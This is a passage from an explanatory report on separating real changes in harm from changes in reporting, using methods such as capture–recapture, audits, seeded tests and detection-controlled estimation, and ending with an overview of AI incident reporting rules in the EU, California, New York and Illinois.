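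*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) develops the same idea formally, for people or firms that can either improve what an authority measures or misreport it. Comparing reported values mixes the two responses, so the paper separates them using later outcomes, which genuine improvement and misreporting affect differently. For example, a factory sends fewer workers to surgeons if it prevents amputations, but not if it only stops logging them.

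A source outside the reporting channel can still be a worse measure than the reports. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, explains that the crime survey tends to miss knife crime because the offence is so concentrated, with half of it in London. The survey can't count murders either, because the victims can't respond. Police records are the better measure of both offences, and hospital admissions for stabbings corroborate the police figures for knife crime.

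Sometimes a source only appears to be independent. American data-breach laws require firms to tell people when their personal information is lost or stolen. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) explains that supporters expect firms to improve their security to protect their reputations. People who receive a warning can also take precautions. These laws can't be evaluated by counting disclosed breaches, because the laws themselves make firms disclose them. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) instead used state data on identity theft from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%.

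The FTC's data are consumer complaints, and a breach notice can change who complains. Someone who receives one may check a bank statement, notice a fraud they would have missed, and report it. If notices made victims 10% more likely to complain, a 6.1% fall in complaints would mean that identity theft had fallen by about 15%. But a victim who gets help from the company that lost the data may not bother to contact the FTC. If the share of victims who complained dropped from 10% to 9.4%, that alone would account for the whole result. Notices seem more likely to increase complaints than reduce them, since their purpose is to make people check for fraud. The study therefore gives some support to the laws but doesn't establish how much they reduced identity theft.

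A better control group would not remove this doubt. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari uses rates of identity theft reports since 2000 from the FTC's database to compare each state that adopts a law with a synthetic control, a weighted average of states that have not yet adopted one. This method can produce a closer match between states, and Kesari also distinguishes laws by whom firms must notify and how the state enforces the duty. But the outcome is still the rate of reports, so the estimate includes any effect of the laws on people's willingness to report. Every state had a breach law by about 2022, so future studies will also lack a permanent control group. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled".

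### Using harms too severe to miss

An anchor outcome removes the detection effect by restricting the comparison to harms that officials almost always record. It introduces a different unknown, however. If s is the share of harmful incidents that are severe, the rate of severe harm is s × h, and

estimate from severe harms = effect of the rule on ln h + effect of the rule on ln s

The change in severe harm, such as deaths, matches the change in all harm only if the rule leaves the ratio of severe to minor harm unchanged. For example, a regulator might use new injury reports to find the machines most likely to kill someone. Deaths could then fall by 30% while total injuries fell by 10%, and an evaluator who relied on deaths would estimate three times the actual improvement.

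Iyengar (2007), in *Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?*, used homicides to evaluate mandatory arrest laws, which require police to arrest a suspect when they have probable cause to believe that he or she assaulted a partner or family member. Counts of reported assaults could not show the laws' effect, because a victim who knows that a call will lead to an arrest may decide not to call. Iyengar instead used FBI homicide data for 1976 to 2003, and assumed that a small share of abusive incidents escalate to murder, so that partner homicides rise and fall with abuse.

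Fourteen states and the District of Columbia had mandatory arrest laws. Compared with the other states, partner homicides there rose by 54% after the laws passed, or by about 35% in a statistical model designed for counts. Iyengar suggested that victims had stopped calling the police. Homicides of children and other close relatives fell by 42%, which fits the explanation, because teachers or doctors, rather than the victims, usually report child abuse. Killings of strangers, friends and colleagues, which the laws did not cover, did not change significantly.

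But this explanation conflicts with using homicide as an anchor. Iyengar reasons that when victims do not call, the police interrupt fewer violent incidents before they become lethal. That would raise s, the share of incidents that end in death, so homicides could increase even if abuse did not. Iyengar acknowledges that the laws might have reduced abuse while increasing homicides, and mentions an earlier analysis of the national crime survey, which suggested that mandatory arrest may reduce both partner violence and the number of cases that reach the police. *Does the certainty of arrest reduce domestic violence?*, the 2009 journal version, discusses reprisals by abusers as a second possible mechanism. Reprisals could also make violence more deadly without making it more common.

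The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. The 2007 paper counts 36,442 partner homicides over 28 years, or about 1,300 a year, which is roughly 0.5 for every 100,000 Americans. Its main estimate is an increase of 0.8 per 100,000, which is larger than the average rate and therefore hard to reconcile with a rise of 54%.

Chin and Cunningham (2019), in *Revisiting the effect of warrantless domestic violence arrest laws*, re-tested the finding with a new difference-in-differences analysis, after updating the classification of each state's law as mandatory, preferred or discretionary. They found no evidence that mandatory arrest had increased partner homicides, and some evidence that discretionary laws, which let officers decide whether to arrest, had reduced killings of current and former spouses. Zeoli, Norris and Brenner (2011), in *Mandatory, Preferred, or Discretionary*, had already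 examined how the classification of these laws changes their estimated effects on partner homicide. Iyengar published a correction to the journal article in 2019.

Even nearly perfect homicide records do not help if the evaluator has the wrong list of states with the rule. Severe harms are also rare, which makes modest effects hard to detect. With 1,300 partner homicides a year, an average state has about 26, and chance alone would commonly move that number up or down by five. A law that prevented a tenth of these homicides would save two or three lives a year in such a state, which is well within the usual variation.

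### Finding a second harm that people report in the same way

Another approach is to choose a comparison outcome, a harm that the same people report through the same channel but that the rule can't prevent. If the rule raises the reporting of both harms by the same proportion, the detection effect cancels:

estimate for the target harm − estimate for the comparison harm = effect of the rule on ln h of the target harm

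Epidemiologists use this reasoning when an intervention against one disease might also make people more likely to see a doctor. They count patients with the disease and patients with a different illness that the intervention should not affect. According to *Design-Ignoring versus Design-Respecting World Models for Epidemiology* (2026), this comparison reveals the real effect only if the intervention changes neither the rate of the comparison illness nor the chance of detecting one illness relative to the other.

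The paper also tests the effect of missing records by sampling records of both illnesses with the same probability within each place and month. The expected share of patients with the target disease stays the same, but the estimates become less precise. The method can therefore tolerate low detection, as long as any change in detection affects both illnesses equally.

In the two-state example, suppose the rule covers every injury but the authority uses the reports only to make machinery safer. Recorded machine injuries rise by 20% relative to the neighbour, while recorded falls from ladders rise by 33%, entirely because of better reporting. Dividing 1.20 by 1.33 gives 0.90, which is the true 10% reduction in machine injuries.

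If employers had already reported most serious falls, records of falls might rise by only 15%, and the same calculation would show machine injuries increasing by 4%. If instead employers fixing their machines also replaced some ladders, and actual falls dropped by 5%, the calculation would show only about half of the real improvement.

It is hard to find a harm that a rule covers but can't prevent. Physical abuse in Western Australia would not qualify, because the new reporting duty did not cover it. Comparing sexual abuse with physical abuse therefore could not remove the duty's effect on detection.

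### Using the delay before prevention

A company can start filing reports on the day a rule takes effect, but it needs time to learn from them and replace dangerous equipment. If the share of incidents reported jumps at once and then stays constant, the initial change in reports is the detection effect, and any later change relative to the control group is the real effect.

Suppose the rule raises reporting from 30% to 40% in the first year but prevents nothing, so records rise by a third relative to the neighbour. By the third year prevention has begun, and records are only 20% higher than they would have been without the rule. The fall in this ratio from 1.33 to 1.20 again equals the true 10% reduction.

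The same numbers would appear if the rule prevented no injuries and reporting slipped from 40% to 36% because staff grew tired of filling in forms. A detection effect that keeps growing can also hide a real improvement. In Western Australia, reports kept climbing for several years after the new duty began. The delay is therefore useful only with some evidence that the reporting rate has stabilised, such as a repeated audit of the same kind of record.

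Organisations may also act before a rule takes effect, as some hospitals seem to have done when states passed infection-reporting laws. If they begin reporting more fully six months early, the period before the rule already contains part of the detection effect, and the jump on the official date looks too small. *Evaluating the effects of policy interventions subject to early adoption* (2026) examines this problem for prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that doctors can consult before they prescribe opioids. It divides a policy's total effect into the effect of early adoption and the effect of the mandate. In some of its simulations, a naive analysis understated the total effect by 6% but the early adoption effect by more than 60%, and it could not isolate the effect of the mandate. An evaluator who uses timing to separate detection from prevention needs this kind of division,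 so an error in the starting date can distort the results much more than it would in a study of a policy's total effect.

### When firms drop below the threshold

Many rules require reports only from firms above a certain size or level of activity. A firm that drops just below the threshold no longer appears in the record, and people who add up the reports count its harm as zero. In the accounting identity, its p falls to zero, but its h may not change.

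The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that industrial sites release. A site generally has to report a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These thresholds depend on how much the site handles, not how much it releases. A factory that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can therefore stop reporting its releases of that chemical. Some researchers had cited a 45% fall in reported releases between 1988 and 1995 as evidence that public disclosure reduces pollution.

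In *What do we really know?* (2008), Bennear used Massachusetts data to estimate how much of such a fall could come from the threshold. An earlier version of the study, which appears under the name Lori Snyder in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), gives the details. Massachusetts requires factories to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Its form also includes an optional question asking factories that have stopped reporting a chemical why they stopped.

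Between 1990 and 1999 there were 3,758 cases in which a factory reported a chemical one year but not the next. Factories answered the optional question in about a third of these cases. In two thirds of the answers, the factory said it still used the chemical, but in amounts below the threshold. In fewer than a fifth, it said it had not used the chemical that year, had eliminated it or had substituted another. When a factory gave no answer, Bennear predicted the reason from how close the factory had been to the threshold, its previous releases, its industry and the year.

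Nobody knows how much these factories went on releasing, so the study calculated the trend under different assumptions.

| Assumed releases after a factory dropped below the threshold | Change in all releases, 1991–1999 | Change in on-site releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as users of the register usually assume | −54% | −71% |
| Declining at the average rate of factories still reporting | −36% | −65% |
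| The same as in the last report, indefinitely | −31% | −38% |

Pollution fell under every assumption, but up to about 40% of the recorded decline in all releases may have come from the threshold. Some evidence supports the last assumption. In 287 cases, a factory dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting, and on average it then reported slightly higher releases than before it left. However, factories that stay close to the threshold may differ from those that leave for good. Counting only the factories that explicitly said they had dropped below the threshold reduces the maximum share from about 40% to 15%.

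Comparisons between factories were even less reliable. When Bennear ranked factories by their releases and divided them into four equal groups, up to 45% could be in the wrong group. In the earlier version, as many as two thirds of the factories in the group with the lowest reported releases belonged in a group with higher releases.

A control group can make this problem harder to notice. If a new policy gives factories in one state a reason to stay below the threshold, reported releases will fall there but not in the neighbouring state, and a difference-in-differences estimate will count the whole fall as cleaner production. Dividing releases by the number of reports doesn't solve the problem. A factory that reports releases of 200, 200 and 150 pounds for three chemicals has an average of about 183 pounds per report. If it stops reporting one of the 200-pound releases, the average drops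 to 175 even though its actual releases haven't changed.

The 2004 version recommends that evaluators also measure the policy's effect on the number of chemicals each factory reports. If that number stays the same while releases fall, the improvement is more likely to be real. Evaluators can also repeat the analysis assuming that every factory that stopped reporting kept releasing as much as before. If the policy still appears to work, its benefit does not depend on the missing reports.

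Lowering the reporting threshold would recover some of the missing data. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds, the number of sites reporting it rose from 1,997 to 8,444 in a year, and recorded releases rose by 19%. About half of the increase in releases came from sites that had not reported lead the year before. But a lower threshold also changes which sites must report, so an evaluator would have to compare the two years using only the sites that the old threshold covered. The study also proposed adding Massachusetts's question about why a site had stopped reporting to the national form, and eliminating thresholds. John Dombrowski, an EPA official who discussed the paper at the agency's workshop, replied that this was "not going to happen" and mentioned that the agency was considering higher thresholds to reduce paperwork.

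## How can the share of incidents that go unreported be estimated?

If evaluators knew the reporting probability, p, they could divide the recorded count by it to recover the true number of incidents. Doing so before and after a rule took effect would show whether harm had changed, but they would still need a comparison group to show that the rule caused the change. Because p is a share of a total that nobody has counted, every estimate of it needs something from outside the official record, such as a second list of incidents, an audit or an assumption.

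### The overlap between two lists

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared two lists of incidents from the same 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses and doctors searched the patients' notes in two stages, much as in a trigger-tool review, and found 303 patient safety incidents, meaning unintended events in care that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Staff had reported 54 incidents through the hospital's routine system. Both lists included 33 of the same incidents, so together they contained 324 distinct incidents.

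Other incidents may have been on neither list, and capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see what share of the next catch carries a mark. In the hospital, the reviewers found 33 of the 54 incidents that staff had reported, or 61%. If they were equally good at finding incidents that staff had not reported, their 303 incidents were 61% of the total. With n₁ and n₂ as the lengths of the two lists, m as the overlap and N as the total,

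m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

This gives 303 × 54 / 33, or about 496 incidents. About 172 of them would be missing from both lists, and p for the reporting system would be 54 out of 496, or 11%. Because the lists share only 33 incidents, the margin of error for the total runs from roughly 400 to 590 from chance alone.

The formula works for a mixture of incidents only if at least one of the lists is equally likely to include every kind, and neither list at this hospital was. All 54 reports were of events that the hospital always expected staff to report, such as falls and drug errors. Staff reported none of the 171 infections, readmissions and similar events that the reviewers found. The overlap therefore shows how well the reviewers spotted falls and drug errors, but not how well they spotted infections.

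For the events that staff were expected to report, the lists contained 118 and 54 incidents with 33 on both, which gives a total of about 193. Adding the 171 others makes 364, well short of 496, although this sum leaves out any infections or readmissions that the reviewers missed. (The article's categories also account for only 310 of its 324 incidents.)

Dividing the incidents further shows how much the answer varies by type.

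| Type of incident | Found in notes | Reported by staff | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 48 | 29 | 25 | 56 |
| Drug problems | 19 | 7 | 2 | 67 |
| Pressure ulcers | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

The reviewers found 86% of the falls that staff had reported but only 29% of the drug problems. Narrower categories make it more plausible that every incident in a category had the same chance of discovery, but they leave very little data in each one. The estimate for drug problems depends on two matches. With three matches the estimate would be 44, and with one it would be 133.

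Staff had reported only 6 of the 136 incidents that injured a patient, which is the most important figure for an evaluator interested in harm. The reviewers had found all six, so the formula implies that they missed no injuries. Six cases are too few to establish that, because a team that missed four injuries in ten would still find all six about one time in twenty.

### When one list influences the other

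Capture–recapture also requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. A nurse who files a report about a fall will probably describe it in the notes too, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Mistakes that nobody notices are an extreme case, because they appear on neither list. If the hospital had made another hundred of them, the estimate would still have been 496.

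Statisticians describe this dependence with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being on one list for incidents that are on the other list and incidents that are not. If a incidents are on both lists, b only on the first and c only on the second, then

number on neither list = odds ratio × b × c / a

If the two lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and the estimate is the hospital's 172 missing incidents. An odds ratio of 3 gives 515 missing incidents, which raises the total from 496 to about 840. Researchers can't calculate the odds ratio from the two lists alone, because they would need to know how many incidents are on neither list. They need a third list or a further assumption.

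Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, showed how much the estimates depend on this assumption. They matched injuries in the BLS survey of employers with workers' compensation claims in six American states between 1998 and 2001. They included only injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days, or more than seven in one state. The table gives the range across the six states.

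| Assumed odds ratio | Injuries in the BLS survey | Injuries in compensation records | Injuries in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 51–76% | 65–93% | 84–97% |
| 3 | 43–73% | 53–88% | 67–93% |
| 5 | 37–71% | 45–85% | 57–90% |

Boden and Ozonoff thought the two lists very likely overlapped more than they would if they were independent. The same person may fill in both, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely appear on either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* describes later interviews with employers, which raised the possibility that some used compensation rules to decide which injuries to record for the survey. The percentages in the first row are therefore best read as upper limits on p.

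Surveys of workers offer a partial check. One in Oregon suggested that 61% of injuries in 2002 led to a compensation claim, the same as Boden and Ozonoff's estimate for the state when they assumed an odds ratio of 5. But a survey in Washington State gave 52%, far below their lowest estimate for that state, 84%. Both surveys included injuries that needed little or no time off, for which workers are less likely to claim, so neither shows which odds ratio is right.

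Reporting was lower still in Michigan. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues matched the same kinds of records for 1999 to 2001. In an average year, the BLS survey accounted for 30,800 injuries and illnesses with more than seven days off work, while the two lists together contained 79,379. The survey thus missed 61% of the cases known from at least one list, a figure that doesn't depend on the lists being independent. Capture–recapture raised the estimated total to 95,033 and the share missed to 68%.

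The formula would have given about 140,000 if applied to all these cases at once. Rosenman and colleagues instead applied it separately to groups defined by type of injury and workplace, then added the results. Grouping deals with differences between workplaces, but in a very small group, one list may have no cases that the other lacks, and the formula then estimates that none are missing from both. This could explain some of the gap between 95,000 and 140,000.

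They then divided the official total for all injuries, 281,567, by the 32.4% that the survey had captured, and concluded that Michigan had about 869,000 injuries a year. This assumes that employers omit minor injuries as often as serious ones. But two checks of employers' own files, cited by Rosenman and colleagues, found that employers had failed to record injuries with lost workdays two to three times as often as injuries in general. The estimate of 869,000 is therefore probably too high, though the finding that the survey missed most of the longer absences is fairly secure.

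Some of the missing cases may not have belonged in the survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that an injury from horseplay belongs in an employer's log but may not qualify for compensation, while in some states an injury a worker suffers while making lunch qualifies for compensation but does not belong in the log. Matching errors can also change the estimate. If Sari and colleagues had missed five of their 33 matches, their estimate would have risen from 496 to 584.

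Boden's *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses: Sensitivity Analysis* tested the effects of several of these problems using Californian records for 2007 and 2008. About 14% of compensation cases with lost time involved a permanent disability but no payment for temporary disability, so it was unclear whether the worker had missed any days. The estimated share of injuries captured by the survey stayed between 42.4% and 49.0% when the analysis included or excluded these cases and changed how it classified firms. The assumption of independence affected the estimate more than any of these choices.

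A constant dependence between lists would distort the totals before and after a rule in roughly the same way, so an evaluator might still estimate the change in harm fairly well. But a reporting rule can also change the dependence. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur every year. Before the rule, the official record contains 300, an insurer's list contains 400, and 120 are on both, so the formula gives the correct total of 300 × 400 / 120, or 1,000. The rule raises the official count to 500, and companies make one clerk responsible for both lists, so 280 incidents now appear on both. The formula then gives 500 × 400 / 280, or 714, which is a 29% drop in estimated incidents even though the actual number is the same.

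### Auditing a random sample

Auditors can avoid relying on an overlap if they draw a random sample of the activity in which harm could occur, search it for incidents, and check which ones people reported. The English hospital study was also an audit of this kind. Its 1,006 admissions came from a random sample of the 9,196 in the period, drawn separately for each specialty.

At least one harmful incident occurred in 110 of the sampled admissions, or 10.9% (margin of error 9.0% to 12.8%). If the sample reflected the hospital's mix of specialties, about 1,000 of all its admissions involved harm (roughly 830 to 1,180). This corrected total still omits any harm that the notes do not reveal.

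The audit also gives an estimate of p, because staff had reported harm in 6 of the 110 admissions, or 5.5%. If they had reported 55 harmful admissions across the whole hospital, dividing 55 by 5.5% would again give a total of 1,000. But with only six reports, the margin for p runs from about 2.5% to 11.4%, so the total could be anywhere between 480 and 2,200. When staff report few of the incidents, scaling up the harm that auditors found is more precise. Dividing the official count by p becomes more precise once p is above about 50%, provided incidents are rare.

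A single audit does not help an evaluator compare two periods. In the imaginary industry whose records rose from 200 to 360, an audit before the mandate would have found that companies reported 20% of incidents, and one after it would have found 45%. Applying the 20% figure to both years gives 1,000 incidents before and 1,800 after, while applying the 45% figure gives 444 and 800. Either way, incidents appear to have risen by 80%, as in the uncorrected records, because dividing both counts by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The evaluator needs an audit in each period to see that incidents fell from 1,000 to 800.

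Each audit also has to be large. With two rounds of 1,006 admissions and a harm rate near 10.9%, a change of up to 2.7 percentage points, a quarter of the rate, could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in harm, the hospital would need to review about 12,000 admissions in each round. That would be expensive, because record review takes a lot of time and labour, as *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* points out.

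Reviewers may also become stricter between rounds. In the English study, when two doctors read the same record, they agreed 90% of the time on whether an incident had occurred, so there was some room for standards to drift. An evaluator can limit the problem by keeping the old records and having one team read those from both periods together, in random order and with the dates hidden. This doesn't help if the rule has led staff to write fuller notes.

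The two checks of employers' files are a rough example of a repeated audit. A 1987 survey of 200 workplaces in Massachusetts and Missouri found that employers had failed to record 10% of all cases, and a 1998 national survey of 250 workplaces found 11%. These figures fit poorly with the theory that worse record-keeping explains most of the fall in logged injuries during the 1990s. They don't refute it, because the surveys covered different places and could not detect injuries that workers had kept from their employers.

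Asking people how they keep records costs less than checking the records. *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey* asked a national sample of 3,703 private workplaces about their recordkeeping. The answers can help explain why employers omit injuries, but not how many they omit. The sample also included only workplaces that had responded to the 2013 injury survey, and those workplaces are probably more careful than the rest.

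### Planting test cases

In a seeded test, an evaluator places known, harmless cases in a system and measures what share of them people detect and report. Airport managers do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. If staff report 60 of 200 planted cases, the estimated detection rate is 30%, with a margin of error from about 24% to 37%. If they also report 90 real incidents, the estimated total is about 300, with a range of 245 to 375.

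Seeded tests resemble capture–recapture, except that the evaluator creates the second list by planting the cases on it. The evaluator therefore knows how many cases the list contains and which records match, but not whether people detect planted cases as often as real ones.

Test designers tend to plant clear examples, whereas many real incidents are ambiguous. Suppose that staff detect 60% of obvious incidents and 10% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 35%. If four fifths of real incidents are subtle, the true detection rate is 20%, and the real total is 75% higher than the total estimated from the test.

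A planted case also tests only the steps that come after it enters the system. A fictional injury report placed in a company's files can show whether managers forward it to the regulator, but it can't show whether an injured worker would have dared to file one. Staff who recognise a test have no reason to hide it, but they might lose their jobs over a real incident. For some harms, including child abuse, no realistic test would be ethical.

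Even an unrealistic test can help measure change. If people detect real incidents half as often as planted ones both before and after a rule, the test overstates p by the same factor each time, and the error cancels from the comparison. This works only if the planted cases stay equally difficult and staff don't learn to recognise them. If staff train under the rule on the textbook examples that the evaluator plants, the test result would rise more than p.

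### Modelling violations and detection together

Regulators often have thousands of inspection records but no second list and no audit. Detection-controlled estimation, which Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, gave its name, tries to separate how often firms break a rule from how often inspectors notice. In its simplest form it has two equations:

Pr(firm i violates) = F(xᵢβ)

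Pr(inspector detects it, if firm i violates) = G(zᵢγ)

Here x stands for characteristics that affect violations, such as a plant's age, and z for characteristics that affect detection, such as which inspector visited. The weights β and γ are unknown. F and G are curves that turn any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Assuming that inspectors never record a violation that did not happen,

Pr(recorded violation at firm i) = F(xᵢβ) × G(zᵢγ)

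A computer searches for the weights that make the inspection results most likely. It scores each set of weights by adding ln(F × G) for every inspection that recorded a violation and ln(1 − F × G) for every inspection that didn't. The term 1 − F × G is the combined probability that the firm complied or that the inspection missed a violation.

The data contain only the product of two probabilities, that a firm violates the rules and that an inspector detects the violation. Separating them is easier with a characteristic that affects detection but not violations, such as an inspector's experience. If inspectors are assigned to firms at random, and experienced inspectors record violations on 30% of their visits while new inspectors record them on 15%, then experienced inspectors must be twice as good at detecting violations. But the share of firms in violation could still be anything from 30%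 to 100%. If it is 60%, the two groups detect 50% and 25% of violations, and if it is 30%, they detect 100% and 50%.

The model relies on the assumed shapes of F and G to choose within that range. The usual curves flatten as a probability approaches 1, so how a characteristic's effect varies between firms helps indicate where on the curve they are. If the assumed shape is wrong, the estimated level of detection can be wrong too, even with a very large number of inspections. Sending the best inspectors to the worst firms would create another problem, because the inspector's identity would then be related to violations as well as to detection.

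*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied the approach to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One version of the model used the number of violations in each period instead of a yes-or-no outcome, and the analysis allowed violations to persist from one inspection to the next. Feinstein used the models to rank plants by their tendency to violate the rules and to study how detection rates varied among inspectors. Feinstein also examined how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the commission's term for significant safety events, which offer a check on the model from outside the inspection records.

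Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, later applied the method to American tax returns, allowing for examiners who detect only part of the evasion on a return. He estimated that the average examiner found about half of it in both 1982 and 1985. Each dollar of evasion detected in 1985 therefore implied $1.96 in total, with a 90% margin of error of $0.49 either way. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers. Feinstein advised caution about the absolute detection rates because the two equations are hard to separate, and the margin of error does not include uncertainty about the assumed curves.

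A reporting rule is harder to evaluate than a change of inspector because it may affect both violations and detection, and so belongs in both equations. Randomly assigning inspectors would still show which of them detected more, but separating the rule's effect on violations from its effect on detection would depend entirely on the assumed curves. Adding even a modest audit would be better than relying on those curves.

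### Adding outside information to under-reported counts

Statisticians who study disease use a related model for counts. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, applied one to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil between 2012 and 2014. In the notation of the accounting identity, the model is

true cases ~ Poisson(E × h)

recorded cases ~ Binomial(true cases, p)

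The true number of cases varies randomly around its expected value, and each case has probability p of being recorded. Further equations let p and the harm rate, h, vary between regions. Stoner and colleagues related h to unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the share of indigenous people. They related p to the share of patients who began treatment within a day, which they took as a sign of how well a region's tuberculosis programme was funded.

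As with the problems that residents report to their city, the records alone can't separate h from p. Stoner and colleagues therefore supplied a prior, a probability distribution for what researchers believe about a quantity before they analyse the data. World Health Organization studies had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years. The team centred the prior for p in a typical region on 88%, with most of its weight between about 70% and 96%.

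By the model's estimate, regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment promptly were about two thirds as likely to record a case as regions where more than 90% did. This comparison comes largely from the data. Tens of thousands of cases may also have gone unrecorded each year, though this national estimate depends heavily on the model's prior.

In simulations where the true count was known, the estimates moved towards the truth and the margins of error remained reliable even when the prior was moderately wrong. With a narrow prior centred on the wrong value, the margins too often excluded the true count. Complete counts for some of the places reduced uncertainty more than a narrower prior did, which is another reason to audit a sample.

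Researchers must also decide which characteristics affect harm and which affect reporting, because the model cannot separate the two effects. If prompt treatment also reduces the spread of tuberculosis, for example, some of its apparent effect on reporting could be an effect on the disease. A new reporting rule raises the same problem. A prior for average p over the whole period would not show how much p changed when the rule began, so an evaluator would need outside information about p both before and after the change.

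The latest figures are also incomplete because some reports arrive late. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) combines a model of these delays with the model of under-reporting. The combined model can estimate how many reports are still to come, but it still needs at least one informative prior to distinguish the amount of harm from the share that gets reported.

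### Finding the limits of what the records can show

Evaluators who can't agree on a single value of p may still agree on a range, and sometimes that is enough to establish whether harm rose or fell. Let r be the recorded count per unit of exposure after the rule, divided by the same figure before it. The accounting identity gives

harm rate after / harm rate before = r × p before / p after

The lowest possible ratio uses the lowest p before and the highest p after, and the highest possible ratio uses the highest p before and the lowest p after. If the ranges are right, harm has certainly fallen when r is below the lowest p after divided by the highest p before, and has certainly risen when r is above the highest p after divided by the lowest p before.

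| Example | p before | p after | Harm fell if records per unit of exposure | Harm rose if records per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary industry | 15–25% | 40–50% | rose by less than 60% | rose by more than 233% |
| Tuberculosis in Brazil, 2012 and 2013 | 78–100% | 73–99% | fell by more than 27% | rose by more than 27% |
| Oregon injuries in the BLS survey, with no change in the range | 45–56% | 45–56% | fell by more than 20% | rose by more than 24% |

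The ranges for Brazil are the World Health Organization's margins of error. Brazil probably recorded more than four fifths of its tuberculosis cases, but a change of a quarter in the recorded rate would still not settle whether the disease had become more common. Oregon's range comes from assuming odds ratios between 1 and 5. These limits are conservative because they allow p to be at opposite ends of its range in the two periods. If the same unknown dependence affected both of Oregon's estimates, the errors would largely cancel and a smaller change in the recorded rate would be enough.

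Knowing only whether p, the share of incidents that get reported, rose or fell can also be enough to tell whether incidents became less common. The German intensive care units tested more and recorded fewer infections, which indicates that actual infections fell. When p and the recorded rate both rise, the evaluator needs to estimate how much p rose to tell whether incidents became more or less common.

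In the imaginary industry, records rose by 80%, which lies between the two limits, so harm could have fallen by as much as 46% or risen by as much as 13%. A better audit after the mandate would not be enough to show that harm fell. Even if it established that p was exactly 45%, harm would be unchanged if p had been 25% before the mandate. To show that harm fell, the evaluator has to lower the upper limit on the earlier p from 25% to about 22%. An audit that found 200 of that year's 1,000 incidents would give a range of roughly 15–25%, and it would have to find about 600 to narrow the range enough. This audit is possible only if the industry still has its records from before the mandate.

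## What do AI incident rules require, and what will their counts measure?

There are almost no official counts of AI incidents yet. California is due to publish its first summary on 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will follow in later years, and the European Union is not required to publish one. But the wording of the rules already shows which events each count will include and which terms of the accounting identity each rule is likely to change.

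| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from | First public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | In practice, probably December 2027 | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 | None required |
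| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to an appropriate authority, such as the police | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | January 2027 | January 2028 |
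| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general; urgent cases as in California | January 2027 | January 2029 |

China may belong in the table too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recognised only the EU, California and New York, so researchers evidently disagree about what qualifies.

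### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Under the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

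The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended, requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

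In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the August 2026 start of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

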